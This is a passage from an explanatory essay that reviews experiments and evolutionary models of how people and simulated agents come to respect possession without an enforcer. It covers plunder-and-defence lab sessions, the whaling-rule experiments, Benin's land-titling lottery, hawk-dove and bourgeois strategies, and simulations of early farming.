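Smith and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of all units in earnings, averaged over the session. Taking moves a unit from one earner to another and leaves this share unchanged, so efficiency is collective welfare as a fraction of its maximum. The researchers ran six sessions in which each person could defend only themselves, and six in which participants could also form groups that shared their defences. The medians in the table are calculated from the session results.

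| | Efficiency in each session, lowest to highest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual defence only** | 11.6%, 13.7%, 14.7%, 21.8%, 60.6%, 88.2% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| **Groups allowed** | 13.3%, 17.6%, 22.7%, 26.7%, 34.4%, 51.4% | 27.7% | 24.7% |

On average, people gave up about two thirds of their possible income. Under the same rules, the average participant earned about $39 in the best session with individual defence and about $5 in the worst. In both successful sessions, participants agreed to stop taking from each other and eventually put everything into earnings and nothing into defence.

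These sessions varied an experiment that Powell and Wilson published in 2008, in which participants could neither chat nor give units to each other. Smith and colleagues allowed both and expected efficiency to rise. They found no significant difference from the eight earlier sessions, whose efficiency all fell between that of the best and worst new sessions.

Participants in every session could use defence, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it. Efficiency also falls by the same amount whether someone turns a unit into a weapon or into defence. But the results do show that a group can lose most of its potential income through conflict even when there is no trade to interrupt, though isolation from trade may have contributed to the losses in the exchange economy of Kimbrough and colleagues.

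The participants' messages give some evidence about distrust, because everyone could see how many units each person held in offence and defence. In one session with two rival groups, a participant asked the other side to move its units out of offence "so i can trust you". In another, someone suggested that everybody take from anyone who still held offensive units. In a third, a participant proposed that all six set up defences and move their offensive units into earnings, but the others did not agree.

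All three of these people were worried about weapons, and the last one wanted more shields. This suggests that a tool others can recognise as purely defensive may cause less distrust than one that also works for attack. Three remarks are weak evidence, though, and a home-made barrier in an exchange economy might well look less friendly than a shield in an economy where everyone is under attack.

### Shared shields and hired guards

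Participants who formed a group automatically shared their defence, so the whole group's units protected each member. Groups should therefore have needed far fewer units per person. A target needs nine units of defence to limit an attacker with three units of offence to a one-in-four chance of success. Five people who protect themselves separately need 45 units in total, but a group of five needs only nine.

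The idea came from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people without a government would form protective associations, and that one would eventually dominate its area because everyone would prefer the strongest protector. Smith and colleagues therefore expected groups to raise efficiency and to merge into one, but neither happened reliably.

One reason may be that group members could also lend each other weapons. Suppose four people with three units of offence each attack someone with nine units of defence. Acting separately, each succeeds a quarter of the time, so they take one unit in total on average. If three of them lend their weapons to the fourth, the chance of success rises to 12 in 21, or 57 percent, and a successful attack takes four units, so the average rises to about 2.3 units. Groups made both defence and taking more effective,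 and fights between groups could easily cancel the benefit of a defence that required fewer resources.

A group's defences also did not protect its members from each other, because when one member attacked another, the software counted only their individual units. In one session all six people belonged to the same group for a while, but they plundered each other as much as before, and the group later broke up. In another, hardly anyone accepted an invitation, and no group formed until two thirds of the session had passed. The average for groups still includes that session.

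Shared defence worked in some cases. One group grew to five members, and the person left outside could no longer get through its defences. The five then moved more of their units into earnings, but earlier plundering still left the session with the lowest efficiency of the six. In the most efficient session with groups, a member of the stronger group invited the others to join. By the end, everyone belonged to that group and all units were in earnings.

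Smith and colleagues concluded that the freedom to form groups did not increase cooperation and might have made conflict worse. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. The mean is lower with groups because two very successful sessions raise the mean for individual defence, but the median is higher with groups. Wilson later cited the study as evidence that tribal feeling encourages wasteful investment in plunder and defence. The sessions include examples of this, but they do not show that groups wasted more than individuals did.

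In that experiment, members did not have to decide whether to share their defence. Bruner and Boyce tested what people do when collective protection depends on voluntary contributions. Participants who could not commit resources in advance contributed nothing, as the model predicts. The saving from a shared defence was apparently not enough to make them contribute.

People can also buy protection from someone stronger. In *Violence, Access, and Competition in the Market for Protection*, Rogers, Smith and Wilson divided participants into "peasants", who generated wealth, and "elites", who could use violence and sold protection. The researchers varied how much access peasants had to elites. Violence among the elites rose sharply when greater access led them to compete for peasants, while limited access let them extract much more tribute. Because the violence destroyed wealth and tribute only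 transferred it, competition between protectors may reduce collective welfare even if peasants pay less for protection.

### Small samples and brief histories

The 72 participants in the experiment of Smith and colleagues amount to only 12 independent observations, because everyone in a session affects everyone else. Efficiency also varied widely between sessions with the same rules. By a rough calculation, six sessions of each type could have revealed only differences in efficiency of about 30 percentage points or more. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that shared defence has no effect, or that chat and gifts made no difference to the results of Powell and Wilson. The same caution applies to averages in the exchange experiments, where one uncooperative person can spoil a session for seven others.

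The participants were students, most of them strangers to each other, who interacted through a screen. Wilson accepts that they brought with them their experience of growing up with property, police and locks. He presents the experiments as a way to see how people with ordinary moral ideas organise a new situation, not as a re-creation of the origin of property. Little can be inferred from such groups about families or villages, whose members know each other and expect to keep meeting. A village might need fences less than eight strangers would, or it might need them more because of old feuds.

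More time would not necessarily have helped. Smith and colleagues point out that some groups reached full cooperation early while others never did, so the length of the session does not explain the difference. Bad experience can also make cooperation harder, whereas Hume expected people to learn restraint from repeated experience of its absence. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson set up three villages that produced and exchanged three goods, one of which people could get only from abroad. Participants with a history of unenforced property rights in the experiment were less able than those with a history of enforced rights to build the personal relationships they needed to specialise and trade over long distances.

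This makes it harder to judge a private defence from one short session. If insecurity damages later trade, a lock that prevents early losses might help more than its immediate effect suggests, provided its owner can still deal with others. But if the lock keeps people apart while they could be learning to trade, the harm might also outlast the session. To find out, researchers would have to give some groups locks at first, remove them later, and compare those groups' subsequent trade with that of groups that never had locks.

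## When do people stop taking from each other without an enforcer?

Some laboratory groups agreed to leave each other's goods alone, while others under the same rules plundered each other until the session ended. Other experiments offer clues about why groups differ by varying whether people can talk, what they are trying to own, who belongs to the group, and which institutions its members have lived under.

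### Talking first

Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, studied 580 students in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. The students played in groups of five that stayed together for 24 periods. In each period, each student divided ten effort tokens among production, taking, private defence and collective protection. At the end, they received cash for the wealth they had accumulated.

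The first token put into production yields 15 units of wealth, each further token yields less, and all ten together yield 70. A token put into taking moves ten units from a chosen victim if the attempt succeeds. Each token a member puts into private defence lowers a taker's chance of success against that member by 10 percentage points. Each token put into collective protection lowers a taker's chance of success against all five members by 6 points, up to a limit of 72 points.

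The fourth production token yields only nine units, while a token of taking yields ten from an undefended victim. A selfish player therefore puts three tokens into production and seven into taking. If all five players do this, each produces 39 units, takes 70 and loses 70, and so earns 39 instead of the 70 each could have earned. If the players are all selfish and know this about each other, the threat of later retaliation cannot restrain them, because they know which period is the last. Promises cannot restrain them either, because there is no penalty for breaking them.

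In 37 groups, members could not communicate. In another 40, they could type messages for four minutes before the first period and for shorter spells after every fourth period. A screen also showed how much each person had produced, taken and lost. A further 39 groups could chat but saw only each person's wealth and latest net gain, which made takers harder to identify. The table gives the average number of tokens per person per period, and what share of the distance from 39 to 70 units the groups covered.

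| | Silent | Chat | Chat, takers hard to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Production** | 4.83 | 8.12 | 7.64 |
| **Taking** | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| **Private defence** | 2.74 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| **Collective protection** | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| **Share of possible gain** | 36.6% | 77.2% | 70.5% |

Even the silent groups put far fewer than seven tokens into taking. Talk more than halved that number and reduced private defence even more. No silent group put an average of eight or more tokens into production, but 25 of the 40 chatting groups with full information and 18 of the 39 with less information did. Production in the chatting groups fell in the last four periods, probably because some members had held back from taking only while they had future gains to protect. It still stayed above production in the silent groups.

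Silent groups put more than half of the effort they diverted from production into private defence. This shows that people who trust each other save effort on guarding as well as on taking. The silent groups would not necessarily have been richer without defence, though, because undefended goods would have been more tempting to take.

Fear of punishment seems to explain little of the improvement, since the two kinds of chatting group did not differ significantly. Ahn and colleagues had assistants classify what people wrote in the first four minutes. Groups took less when more members endorsed a common plan, mentioned trust, or cited an example in the instructions in which everybody only produces. Proposals to punish thieves by taking from them were not clearly linked to how much a group took, but the people who made them accounted for a larger share of their group's taking. Groups that agreed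 on collective protection took more than groups that agreed on other plans, perhaps because their members trusted each other less to begin with. These are correlations, so members may have mentioned trust because they already trusted each other, which could also explain why they took less.

In one American group, a participant suggested that each member put three tokens into collective protection. Another replied that "we don't need protection if nobody steals", and from the fourth period to the second-to-last, all five members put all their tokens into production. An Austrian group made a similar agreement, but one member put all ten of his tokens into taking in the first period, and the group never recovered. He earned 6 percent more than the group's average, but 9 percent less than he would have if everyone had kept to production.

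Participants could not connect the names in the chat with the names on the playing screen, so they could take from others and still object to stealing in the chat. A Mexican participant who was the first to break an agreement complained to the others, "didn't we say 'no stealing' and stuff?" By the end of the fourth period, all five members of the group had taken from someone.

In a companion experiment, groups without chat could vote to make contributions to collective protection compulsory. Selfish members who calculated correctly would have achieved 81 percent of the possible gain. The actual groups achieved 48 percent, less than the groups that could only talk.

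By contrast, Smith and colleagues had found no significant improvement when they let people chat, but they ran too few sessions to rule one out. The four minutes of talk before anyone could take anything may also have helped, since nobody yet had a theft to avenge.

### Rules that suit the resource

An agreement not to steal works only if people agree on what counts as stealing. This is fairly clear when each person produces goods in a separate field, but much less clear when several people chase the same wild animal.

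The legal scholar Robert Ellickson used whaling in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to argue that people can settle questions of ownership without a state. British whalers off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and rarely dive. A whale belonged to a boat while a harpoon line connected them, and anyone could pursue it once it broke loose. American whalers hunted sperm whales, which swim faster and could drag an attached boat under water. Under their rule, the first boat to harpoon a whale owned it even without a line, as long as the boat stayed in pursuit. Ellickson concluded that the whalers in each fishery had adopted the least wasteful rule for it.

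It is easy to fit an explanation to facts that are already known, so Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment with 144 students (*The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, 2012). Participants moved stick figures around a screen and threw lines at moving circles, which were worth a dollar each in the first 12 groups. A plain line cost 10 cents. A 20-cent line also turned the circle the thrower's colour, which recorded who had hit it.

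Anyone could throw a line at a circle that someone else was already pulling in. If both succeeded, each received a quarter of the circle and the remaining half was lost. The second thrower gained 15 cents after paying for a plain line, and the first lost 75 cents. Taking from others was therefore much more wasteful in this experiment than in the exchange economy of Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson.

Participants hunted in pairs for 13 periods and then in groups of six for another 13. Six groups had easy prey, which the first line secured three times out of four. The other six groups had hard prey, which moved 50 percent faster and which the first line secured only one time in four. Wilson and colleagues expected the British rule to prevail with easy prey and the American rule, together with coloured lines, with hard prey.

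In three of the six groups with easy prey, people largely stopped interfering with each other's catches. These groups averaged 1.8 wasteful throws per period over their last six periods, while the other three averaged 8.0. The groups with hard prey averaged 4.3, adjusted for the extra lines they needed, and none became as orderly as the best groups with easy prey.

In each of the three orderly groups, someone proposed the British rule soon after the pairs merged. One participant phrased it as "first tagged first served". In another of these groups, a member ignored the agreement and boasted about it. The others agreed to take only from that person, who eventually complied. This suggests that targeted retaliation can support a rule if everyone can see who broke it, although proposals to retaliate did not generally help Ahn and colleagues' groups.

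The more specific prediction failed, because all six groups with hard prey acted in line with the British rule more often than the American one. A coloured line cost twice as much as a plain one, so some participants may have found the American rule too expensive. The experiment supports the claim that the kind of resource affects whether order emerges, but it does not show that groups discover the best rule for each resource.

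### Choosing one's neighbours

Half the groups with easy prey succeeded and half failed, so Wilson and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on who was in the group. They recruited 12 people at a time and let them hunt easy prey in pairs for 13 periods. Then, without telling anyone, they combined the three pairs that had interfered least with each other into a "civil" group and the other three into a "rude" one.

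In the last six periods with easy prey, the civil groups averaged 1.6 wasteful throws per period and the rude groups averaged 4.9. People's early conduct therefore predicted how they behaved with new companions, though imperfectly. The difference between the civil and rude groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one rude group went from 12 wasteful throws in its first period to one. Early conduct may also reflect experience as much as character, because someone who spends 13 periods with a considerate partner has reason to expect consideration from others.

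The researchers then replaced the easy prey with hard prey for 13 more periods, again without announcing the change. Wasteful throws in the civil groups had been falling, but now they rose on average, and the change was statistically clear in three of the six groups. In one group's last periods, a participant said that the rules "seemed to have changed", and another urged everyone to "just keep to the old rules". The civil groups' use of the American rule showed no clear trend, so they did not replace the British rule with it.

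Wilson and colleagues interpret this as the breakdown of a rule that no longer suited the prey. That is plausible, but no civil group kept hunting easy prey for the same length of time for comparison, so fatigue or the approaching end of the session could explain part of the rise, especially as disorder varied most towards the end.

In an earlier experiment by two members of the team, participants could migrate between three separate regions, and one of their main reasons for moving was to establish property rights. The migrants almost stopped taking from each other and their wealth grew strongly, while those who did not migrate remained poor.

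Sorting can create peaceful groups without making anyone more honest, so these groups offer limited lessons for others. Cooperative people need somewhere to go, and when they leave, those who stay behind have fewer cooperative neighbours. A peaceful group also needs some way to deal with takers who follow it. Wilson and colleagues point out that unruly outsiders could destabilise a community that follows either whaling rule.

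### A lottery for land rights

People also bring habits from the institutions they live under. The ideal way to measure the effect of these habits is to assign institutions to whole communities at random, as the government of Benin did. A public lottery selected 294 villages from 576 eligible applicants, and in 2010 and 2011 the government surveyed their land and registered who held each plot. The other 282 villages kept their customary rights, which local authorities continued to administer.

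Fabbri, Dari-Mattiacci and Rizzolli, in *Strangers' property*, visited 16 reformed and 16 unreformed villages about ten years later. Each of 575 people decided twice how many of ten tokens, worth about $0.85 in total, to take from an anonymous person, once from someone in their own village and once from a stranger in another. They moved the tokens between envelopes in private, so the victim could not retaliate and the experimenter on site did not see the choice.

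| Average number of tokens taken | Reformed villages | Unreformed villages |
|---|---|---|
| **From strangers** | 4.36 | 4.96 |
| **From fellow villagers** | 3.34 | 3.76 |

People in reformed villages took 12 percent less from strangers and 11 percent less from fellow villagers. They still favoured their own village about as much as people elsewhere did.

The effect seems to depend on whether people could use their new rights. Participants near a paved road expected a lawsuit to cost about a third of what those farther away expected. Near the roads, people in reformed villages took an average of 4.05 tokens from strangers, compared with 4.63 in unreformed villages. Farther away, the averages were almost equal, at 5.04 and 5.16. The reform also made a clear difference among people with higher incomes, but not among people with lower incomes.

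In *The Virtuous Cycle of Property*, Fabbri and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) had estimated that the reform reduced taking by much more, 40 to 60 percent. They had studied 127 people in 16 other villages in 2017, who made the same kind of decision about fellow villagers. The later study had more than four times as many participants and twice as many villages, so its estimate of 11 percent is probably closer to the truth.

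In the smaller study, people in the unreformed villages most often took five of the ten tokens, and only 5 percent took nothing. In the reformed villages, the most common choice was to take nothing, which 26 percent did. Taking five divides the tokens equally, so it may reflect a norm of sharing rather than respect for possession. A norm against taking would produce this shift, whereas greater generosity alone should also have changed how much people gave.

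Fabbri and colleagues found no sign of greater generosity in the reformed villages, since people in both kinds of village donated about the same amount to a charity. Nor did the villages differ noticeably in income, education or how honestly people reported dice rolls. Participants took less from strangers who had earned their tokens through a tedious task than from those who had received them by luck (4.27 against 5.05), but the reform reduced taking by a similar amount in both cases. In a separate coordination game, people in reformed villages were somewhat more willing to accept an outcome that favoured the other player. The link between this willingness and taking was too weak to establish why the reform reduced taking, and the researchers left that question open.

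The restraint in Benin arose with the help of an enforcer, because the reform gave people titles that state courts recognise. The experiment shows that people still exercise some of that restraint where no court or neighbour can punish them. This supports a position between Hobbes and Hume, in which a government helps to create a norm that then restrains people even where the government is absent. Since the courts continued to operate outside the game, the results do not show how long the norm would survive without them.

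### Goods that can be copied

Grain, tokens and whales are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments*, by the economist Joy Buchanan, describes an experiment that she and Bart Wilson published in 2014 on goods that other people could copy. When the researchers protected participants' creations from copying, some participants specialised in making new ones, which earned them money and benefited others.

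Participants who had never had protection against copying did not call it theft when others copied their work. The only explicit objection came from someone who had had protection and then lost it. He told the others to "stop re-selling my colors" and threatened to stop making new ones. By contrast, participants in experiments with rivalrous goods had accused each other of "stealing", even though the instructions avoided such words.

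This difference makes sense, since copying deprives the maker only of possible sales. The one complaint suggests that protection can create a sense of entitlement, but one remark is not enough to establish this. People who said nothing may still have resented copying and seen no point in complaining.

### Did the participants create norms or remember them?

Adults in laboratory experiments already know that stealing is wrong, so when they stop taking from each other, they may just be applying a norm they learned as children. This is a serious objection to using these experiments as evidence that property norms arise unaided.

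Some evidence supports the idea that participants bring norms about taking with them into the experiment. In the silent groups of Ahn and colleagues, up to 40 percent of participants at some universities took nothing in the first period, before they could have learned anything from the others. The same people tended to take less later. Participants also took less in the United States and Austria, where survey respondents express more trust in other people than in the other three countries. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that participants supply their own context even when instructions are neutral. Some of their students compared chasing circles to fishing or an Easter egg hunt, and one asked the others to be "no pirates".

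The whaling experiment supports Wilson's reply that participants still have to organise a new situation. In one civil group, a circle bearing one participant's colour broke loose and another participant caught it. The first demanded half, and the second refused, saying the first had lost it. Both were relying on workable rules, but the rules conflicted, and a general belief that stealing is wrong does not settle who owns an escaped circle.

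"First come, first served" is familiar from queues and playgrounds. Groups favoured a version of it with both kinds of prey, as we would expect if they were applying a rule they already knew. But the lower price of plain lines could explain the same pattern, so the experiment cannot show whether groups invented the rule or borrowed a familiar one.

Ahn and colleagues recruited the silent and the chatting participants from the same universities, so both arrived with similar beliefs. Yet the groups that could talk achieved about twice as much of the possible gain as the silent groups. Knowing that theft is wrong was therefore not enough, and participants also had to come to expect restraint from the four strangers in their group during the session. The experiments give good evidence that people can build such expectations without an enforcer, but much weaker evidence that they invent the idea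 of ownership or the content of a rule.

Researchers can also vary people's past experiences. The Beninese lottery did this outside the laboratory, and Kimbrough and colleagues did it in the laboratory through histories of enforced and unenforced rights in their three-village economy. Both methods can show how much a particular experience adds to the norms people already have, though neither removes those norms.

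A cleaner test of invention would use a resource for which the most productive rule contradicts everyday ideas of ownership. For example, prey might be easiest for some groups to catch if it belonged to the last person to strike it, and for others if it belonged to the first. Signalling a claim would have to take the same effort under both rules. Researchers would privately ask each participant which acts are wrong and what others are likely to do, before any contact and again at the end. They would then replace members one at a time until no founders remained. If the two kinds of group settled on opposite rules, and newcomers learned and kept them, the participants could not simply have brought those rules with them.

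Even then, the participants would already understand ownership. Researchers cannot recruit adults who don't, but they can build simulated agents that start without that understanding.

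## Can respect for possession arise through simple adaptation?

In evolutionary models, each agent follows a fixed strategy, such as "always fight". Strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful animals have more offspring or because people copy those who do well. The agents do not need to understand ownership, or even their own strategy. If most agents in such a model end up leaving things with whoever holds them, upbringing cannot be the reason.

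### Hawks, doves and holders

In the hawk-dove game, two agents both want a prize worth 2, such as a patch of ground. A hawk always fights for it. A dove shares with another dove but leaves when a hawk attacks. Two doves therefore get 1 each, while a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other loses 4 through injury, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average.

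In a population of doves everyone earns 1, but a single hawk among them earns 2, so hawks spread. If hawks make up a share *p* of the population, a hawk earns −*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p* on average and a dove earns 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/2, so the population then stays half hawks and half doves, and everyone earns 0.5 on average. A quarter of all meetings are fights, and the injuries cancel half the value of the prizes.

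If the value of the prize exceeds the harm from an injury, everyone becomes a hawk. *Game theory in biology*, a review by Leimar and McNamara (2023), gives the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, who fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony.

In 1976, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed contests in which both animals can tell which of them is the holder. This allows another strategy, which Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", of fighting as the holder and yielding as the intruder. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left, assuming that each agent is the holder in half of its meetings.

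| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Bourgeois** | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

When two bourgeois agents meet, the holder keeps the prize and the intruder leaves without a fight. Each agent averages 1, twice as much as in the mixed population. A lone hawk among them gets 2 as the holder but −1 when it attacks a bourgeois holder, so it averages 0.5. A lone dove gets 1 as the holder, because a bourgeois intruder shares with it, and nothing as the intruder, so it also averages 0.5. Since neither can spread, biologists call the bourgeois strategy evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can invade once almost everyone follows it.

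The bourgeois strategy can also spread from very small numbers. In the population of half hawks and half doves, a lone bourgeois agent earns 0.5, like everyone else. It does better only when it meets another bourgeois agent, so the strategy spreads slowly at first and then faster.

The economist Robert Sugden applied this kind of reasoning to human property in 1986. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution* (Bowles and Choi, 2016) cites him for the point that widespread private property can spare a group harmful contests and so raise its members' payoffs. The result resembles Hume's convention of stable possession, except that nobody has to foresee the benefit.

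A bourgeois intruder benefits from holding back only because holders fight. If holders stopped fighting, hawks would do better and take over. The game therefore explains a convention that rests on deterrence, but not why anyone would leave an unguarded prize alone, which was the earlier test for a norm.

Holders' readiness to fight can also fade when nobody challenges them. *The continuing evolution of ownership* presents a model in which some agents obtain resources from the environment and others only demand them. Some of those who obtain resources resist demands, and others give in. Suppose a resource adds 3 to an agent's payoff, obtaining it subtracts 1, a fight subtracts 1 from each side, and demanders win half their fights. If everyone resists, each earns 2, while a lone demander earns 0.5. But agents who would give in also earn 2 when nobody makes demands, so they can become more common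 by chance. Once they exceed 60 percent of the population, a demander earns more than 2 and demanding spreads.

Respect for possession spreads in these models if agents copy whoever does well overall, but not if they copy an opponent who has just earned more than they did. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* examines agents who compare themselves only with the opponent they have just met. A hawk earns more than any dove it meets, so doves turn into hawks until only hawks remain. With the payoffs used here, everyone then earns −1. The bourgeois strategy would not prevent this, because when a hawk meets a bourgeois agent, the hawk averages 0.5 and the bourgeois agent −0.5.

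### Why don't intruders win?

The opposite rule is just as stable in the basic game. If every agent fights as the intruder and yields as the holder, each prize changes hands without a fight. As before, everyone averages 1, and a lone hawk or dove averages 0.5.

If some agents follow the bourgeois rule and others follow the opposite, intruder-wins rule, then when the two kinds meet, both fight and get −1 half the time, and both yield and share the prize the other half, so each averages 0. Agents average 1 with their own kind, so whichever rule more than half the population follows takes over. The payoffs don't favour the holder, yet according to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, the intruder-wins rule is almost nonexistent in nature, and theorists can explain this only by assuming some further difference between holders and intruders.

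Repeated contests may provide such a difference. If intruders always win, an evicted holder becomes the intruder and can take the prize straight back, so two animals could keep swapping places without either having time to eat. The basic game leaves this out because it ends after one contest with a fixed prize. Hanna Kokko and two colleagues argued in 2006 for "self-consistent" models, in which the value of a territory depends on how the rest of the population behaves. A site that yields one unit of food a day is worth ten units to an animal that expects to stay for ten days, but only one to an animal that expects to be evicted tomorrow.

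Repeated encounters can also lead to arrangements that don't depend on who holds the resource. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* simulated pairs of animals that repeatedly came into conflict over resources. When the resource was worth little, some populations evolved to take turns, while in others one animal consistently dominated the other.

The holder may also value the prize more than the intruder does. Suppose it is worth 3 to the holder and still 2 to the intruder. Bourgeois agents then average 1.5 against each other, followers of the intruder-wins rule average 1 against each other, and both types average 0.25 when they meet the other type. The bourgeois rule spreads once more than 37.5 percent of the population follows it, down from 50 percent. If the prize is worth more than 4 to the holder, the intruder-wins rule collapses, because a holder does better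 by fighting than by giving way, even against an intruder who is certain to fight back.

The effort of moving to a new site works in the same way. A newcomer may have to build a nest or find out where the food is, so the site is worth less to it than to an animal already settled there. Tom Sherratt and Mike Mesterton-Gibbons reviewed the competing explanations in *The evolution of respect for property* (2015).

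The economist Herbert Gintis linked the holder's higher valuation to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because it is theirs. In his model, which combines the hawk-dove game with a contest of endurance, this effect amounts to respect for private property without legal enforcement. In *The evolution of private property* (2007), he argues that many species have "natural" private property of this sort, because they recognise whoever already occupies a territory.

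One of his examples is the speckled wood butterfly, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. Davies netted a male, waited until another had arrived in his patch, and then released the first. The new occupant won every time. Gintis called this test elegant and unambiguous (quoted in Econlib, 2013). The result is what one would expect if the butterflies followed a pure convention, since the winner's only obvious advantage was possession.

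Later studies did not confirm the result. Leimar and McNamara describe field observations in which a male who had left his patch for a while usually won it back from the newcomer. In a large outdoor cage, males who had recently met females near a territory persisted longer, which improved their chances of winning. The reviewers conclude that holders usually win because they fight better or have more reason to persist. These findings are weak evidence for a convention. They support the idea that holders value their territory more, but suggest that, at least in this species, the extra value comes from what they have found there.

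### Defence that stops nothing

Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, describe how possession can become stable without a shared rule about holders. In their model, holders differ in how often they fight, and potential thieves can learn who fights more from experience or by watching others. Thieves who avoid those holders do better, so caution spreads. Once thieves are cautious, holders benefit from fighting more often because it keeps thieves away.

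This can happen even if fighting saves none of the goods. Suppose a thief always gets away with three units, and the holder loses one more unit by fighting. If thieves cannot tell holders apart, fighting only adds to the holder's loss. Now suppose thieves can tell them apart, and one holder fights half the time and suffers theft at half of all opportunities. That holder gains by fighting a little more often if each extra percentage point of fighting reduces the theft rate by more than a seventh of a point.

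A fierce holder is protected because thieves can recognise it in advance, like the car models that Mexican thieves knew carried a tracker. Part of its gain may come from displacing theft onto meeker neighbours. Hinsch and Komdeur asked when defence would evolve, so stable ownership in their model does not show that the population as a whole is better off.

### Farming and private property

In the hawk-dove game, the prize already exists, but a farmer has to decide whether to grow a crop that others might claim. The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi used an extended version of the game to study how farming began about 12,000 years ago.

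Mobile hunter-gatherers almost certainly shared much of their food with the whole group, so anyone who planted a field would have done the work and then had to share the harvest. Respect for private possession would have let them keep it, but would have been hard to establish among foragers because their food was mobile and scattered, and it was often unclear who held what. Farming was also not productive enough to make up for the sharing. Bowles and Choi calculate from data on 15 crops and 5 foraging populations that an hour of early farming yielded on average only 63 percent of the food energy that an hour of foraging did.

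Unclear possession can be added to the hawk-dove game by supposing that in a fraction *e* of meetings, both bourgeois agents believe they are the holder, so they fight. Their average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − 2*e*. A lone dove among them earns (1 − *e*)/2, which is more than they earn once *e* exceeds one third, and the bourgeois strategy is no longer stable. Such disputes are rarer over a standing crop or stored grain than over a wounded animal or a tree full of honey.

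In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, Bowles and Choi (2013) simulated groups whose members either foraged or farmed and followed one of three strategies. "Sharers" divided their food and gave all of it up to anyone who claimed it. "Bourgeois" agents kept what they held and claimed what they could, but left others' farmed food alone because it was clear whose it was. "Civics" shared like sharers but joined forces against any bourgeois agent who refused to share.

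Agents occasionally changed their strategy or moved to another group, and groups sometimes fought each other. Farming yields varied with the climate, which the researchers reconstructed from ice cores in 20-year steps.

In the simulation, farming and private property had to arise together. Crops and herds gave agents something they could clearly possess, and private possession gave them a reason to farm. A few agents who adopted only one of the two usually failed. The combination took hold in only 31 of 1,000 simulated metapopulations (sets of groups linked by migration), according to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *Agriculture and property (2013)*. Where it did, the change was slow and sometimes stalled, and agents combined farming with foraging for very long periods.

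The rarity fits the historical record, in which farming arose independently perhaps a dozen times at most. But the figure of 31 in 1,000 depends on the model's settings, so it is not an estimate of how likely farming actually was.

Bowles and Choi (2016) suggest that private property came before farming. When the climate became more stable, some foragers could settle at rich sites and defend their dwellings and territory. If such a site was also suitable for crops, its residents already had a property rule that made farming worthwhile. Archaeologists have found private stores and other signs of individual property at early farming sites, but property rules leave fewer traces than grain, so it is difficult to establish whether property or farming came first.

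In *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015) tested how much the simulation depended on its settings. They ran it with 12 million random combinations of 11 settings and looked for those in which many agents were farming by 9,000 years ago. Their article in The Conversation, *Why we think the very first farmers were small groups with property*, reports that groups of about four to six people did best, that property rights mattered, and that farming could begin even if it produced less food than foraging. Because they selected the runs that reproduced a known outcome, the analysis shows which conditions could have led to farming, but not whether early farmers lived under them.

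### A rule the agents did not have

Bowles and Choi included the bourgeois strategy in their model, so their agents could adopt it. In his study of costless theft, Kimbrough saw what can happen when a model lacks the rule people turn out to want.

*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* combined simulated agents with experiments on people. The agents adapted through hill climbing and reciprocity. In hill climbing, an agent makes a small change, keeps it if earnings rise, and reverses it if they fall. Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you.

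In the exchange economy described earlier, hill climbing does not lead agents to specialise further once they have found the best mix for working alone. For a red specialist, making a little more red and a little less blue would then reduce earnings. With reciprocity, one agent can give away some spare red items and receive blue ones in return, which lets both specialise a little more and benefit from it.

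Kimbrough first tuned the agents to reproduce how people had behaved when the software protected property. He then used the agents to predict what people would do when anyone could take anything, and tested the prediction in an experiment. The prediction failed because most groups turned to mutual taking, in which people let others take some of their goods and took goods in return. The agents matched people's behavior again once Kimbrough added this convention to the model.

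The agents were bound to resemble people fairly well under protected property, since Kimbrough had adjusted them to do so. The failed prediction is more informative, because he had fixed the settings before he saw the new data. The final match is weaker evidence that the agents adapt as people do, since he had already seen which convention to add, but it shows that agents with very simple rules can keep such a convention going once they have it. Six sessions are too few to show how often other groups would arrive at mutual taking.

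Under the convention of open fields and closed houses that the groups discussed, an item's location determines whether someone may take it, and the holder can change whether it may be taken by moving it. This differs from both the bourgeois rule and its mirror image. Hawks, doves and bourgeois agents cannot follow such a convention, because they can respond only to who holds the prize. Reciprocity may have created a further obstacle for Kimbrough's agents. An agent that treats every loss as an injury will retaliate or stop giving, whereas people could agree that taking from a field was an invitation to take something back.

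His results support a distinction between selecting a convention, where agents come to follow one of the strategies a researcher has given them, and inventing one, where they arrive at a rule the researcher did not supply. The hawk-dove models and the farming simulation concern selection. They show that respect for possession can spread without an enforcer once a few agents practise it, and that it lasts if holders fight back and possession is clear. They do not explain how the first agents came to practise it.

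Selection can still explain much of the variety among property rules. In a related simulation, *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement* (Kimbrough, 2011) found that the structure of property rights varied with how resources were distributed, how scarce they were and whether they renewed themselves. Two societies' rules may therefore differ because of their surroundings, even if both started with the same options.

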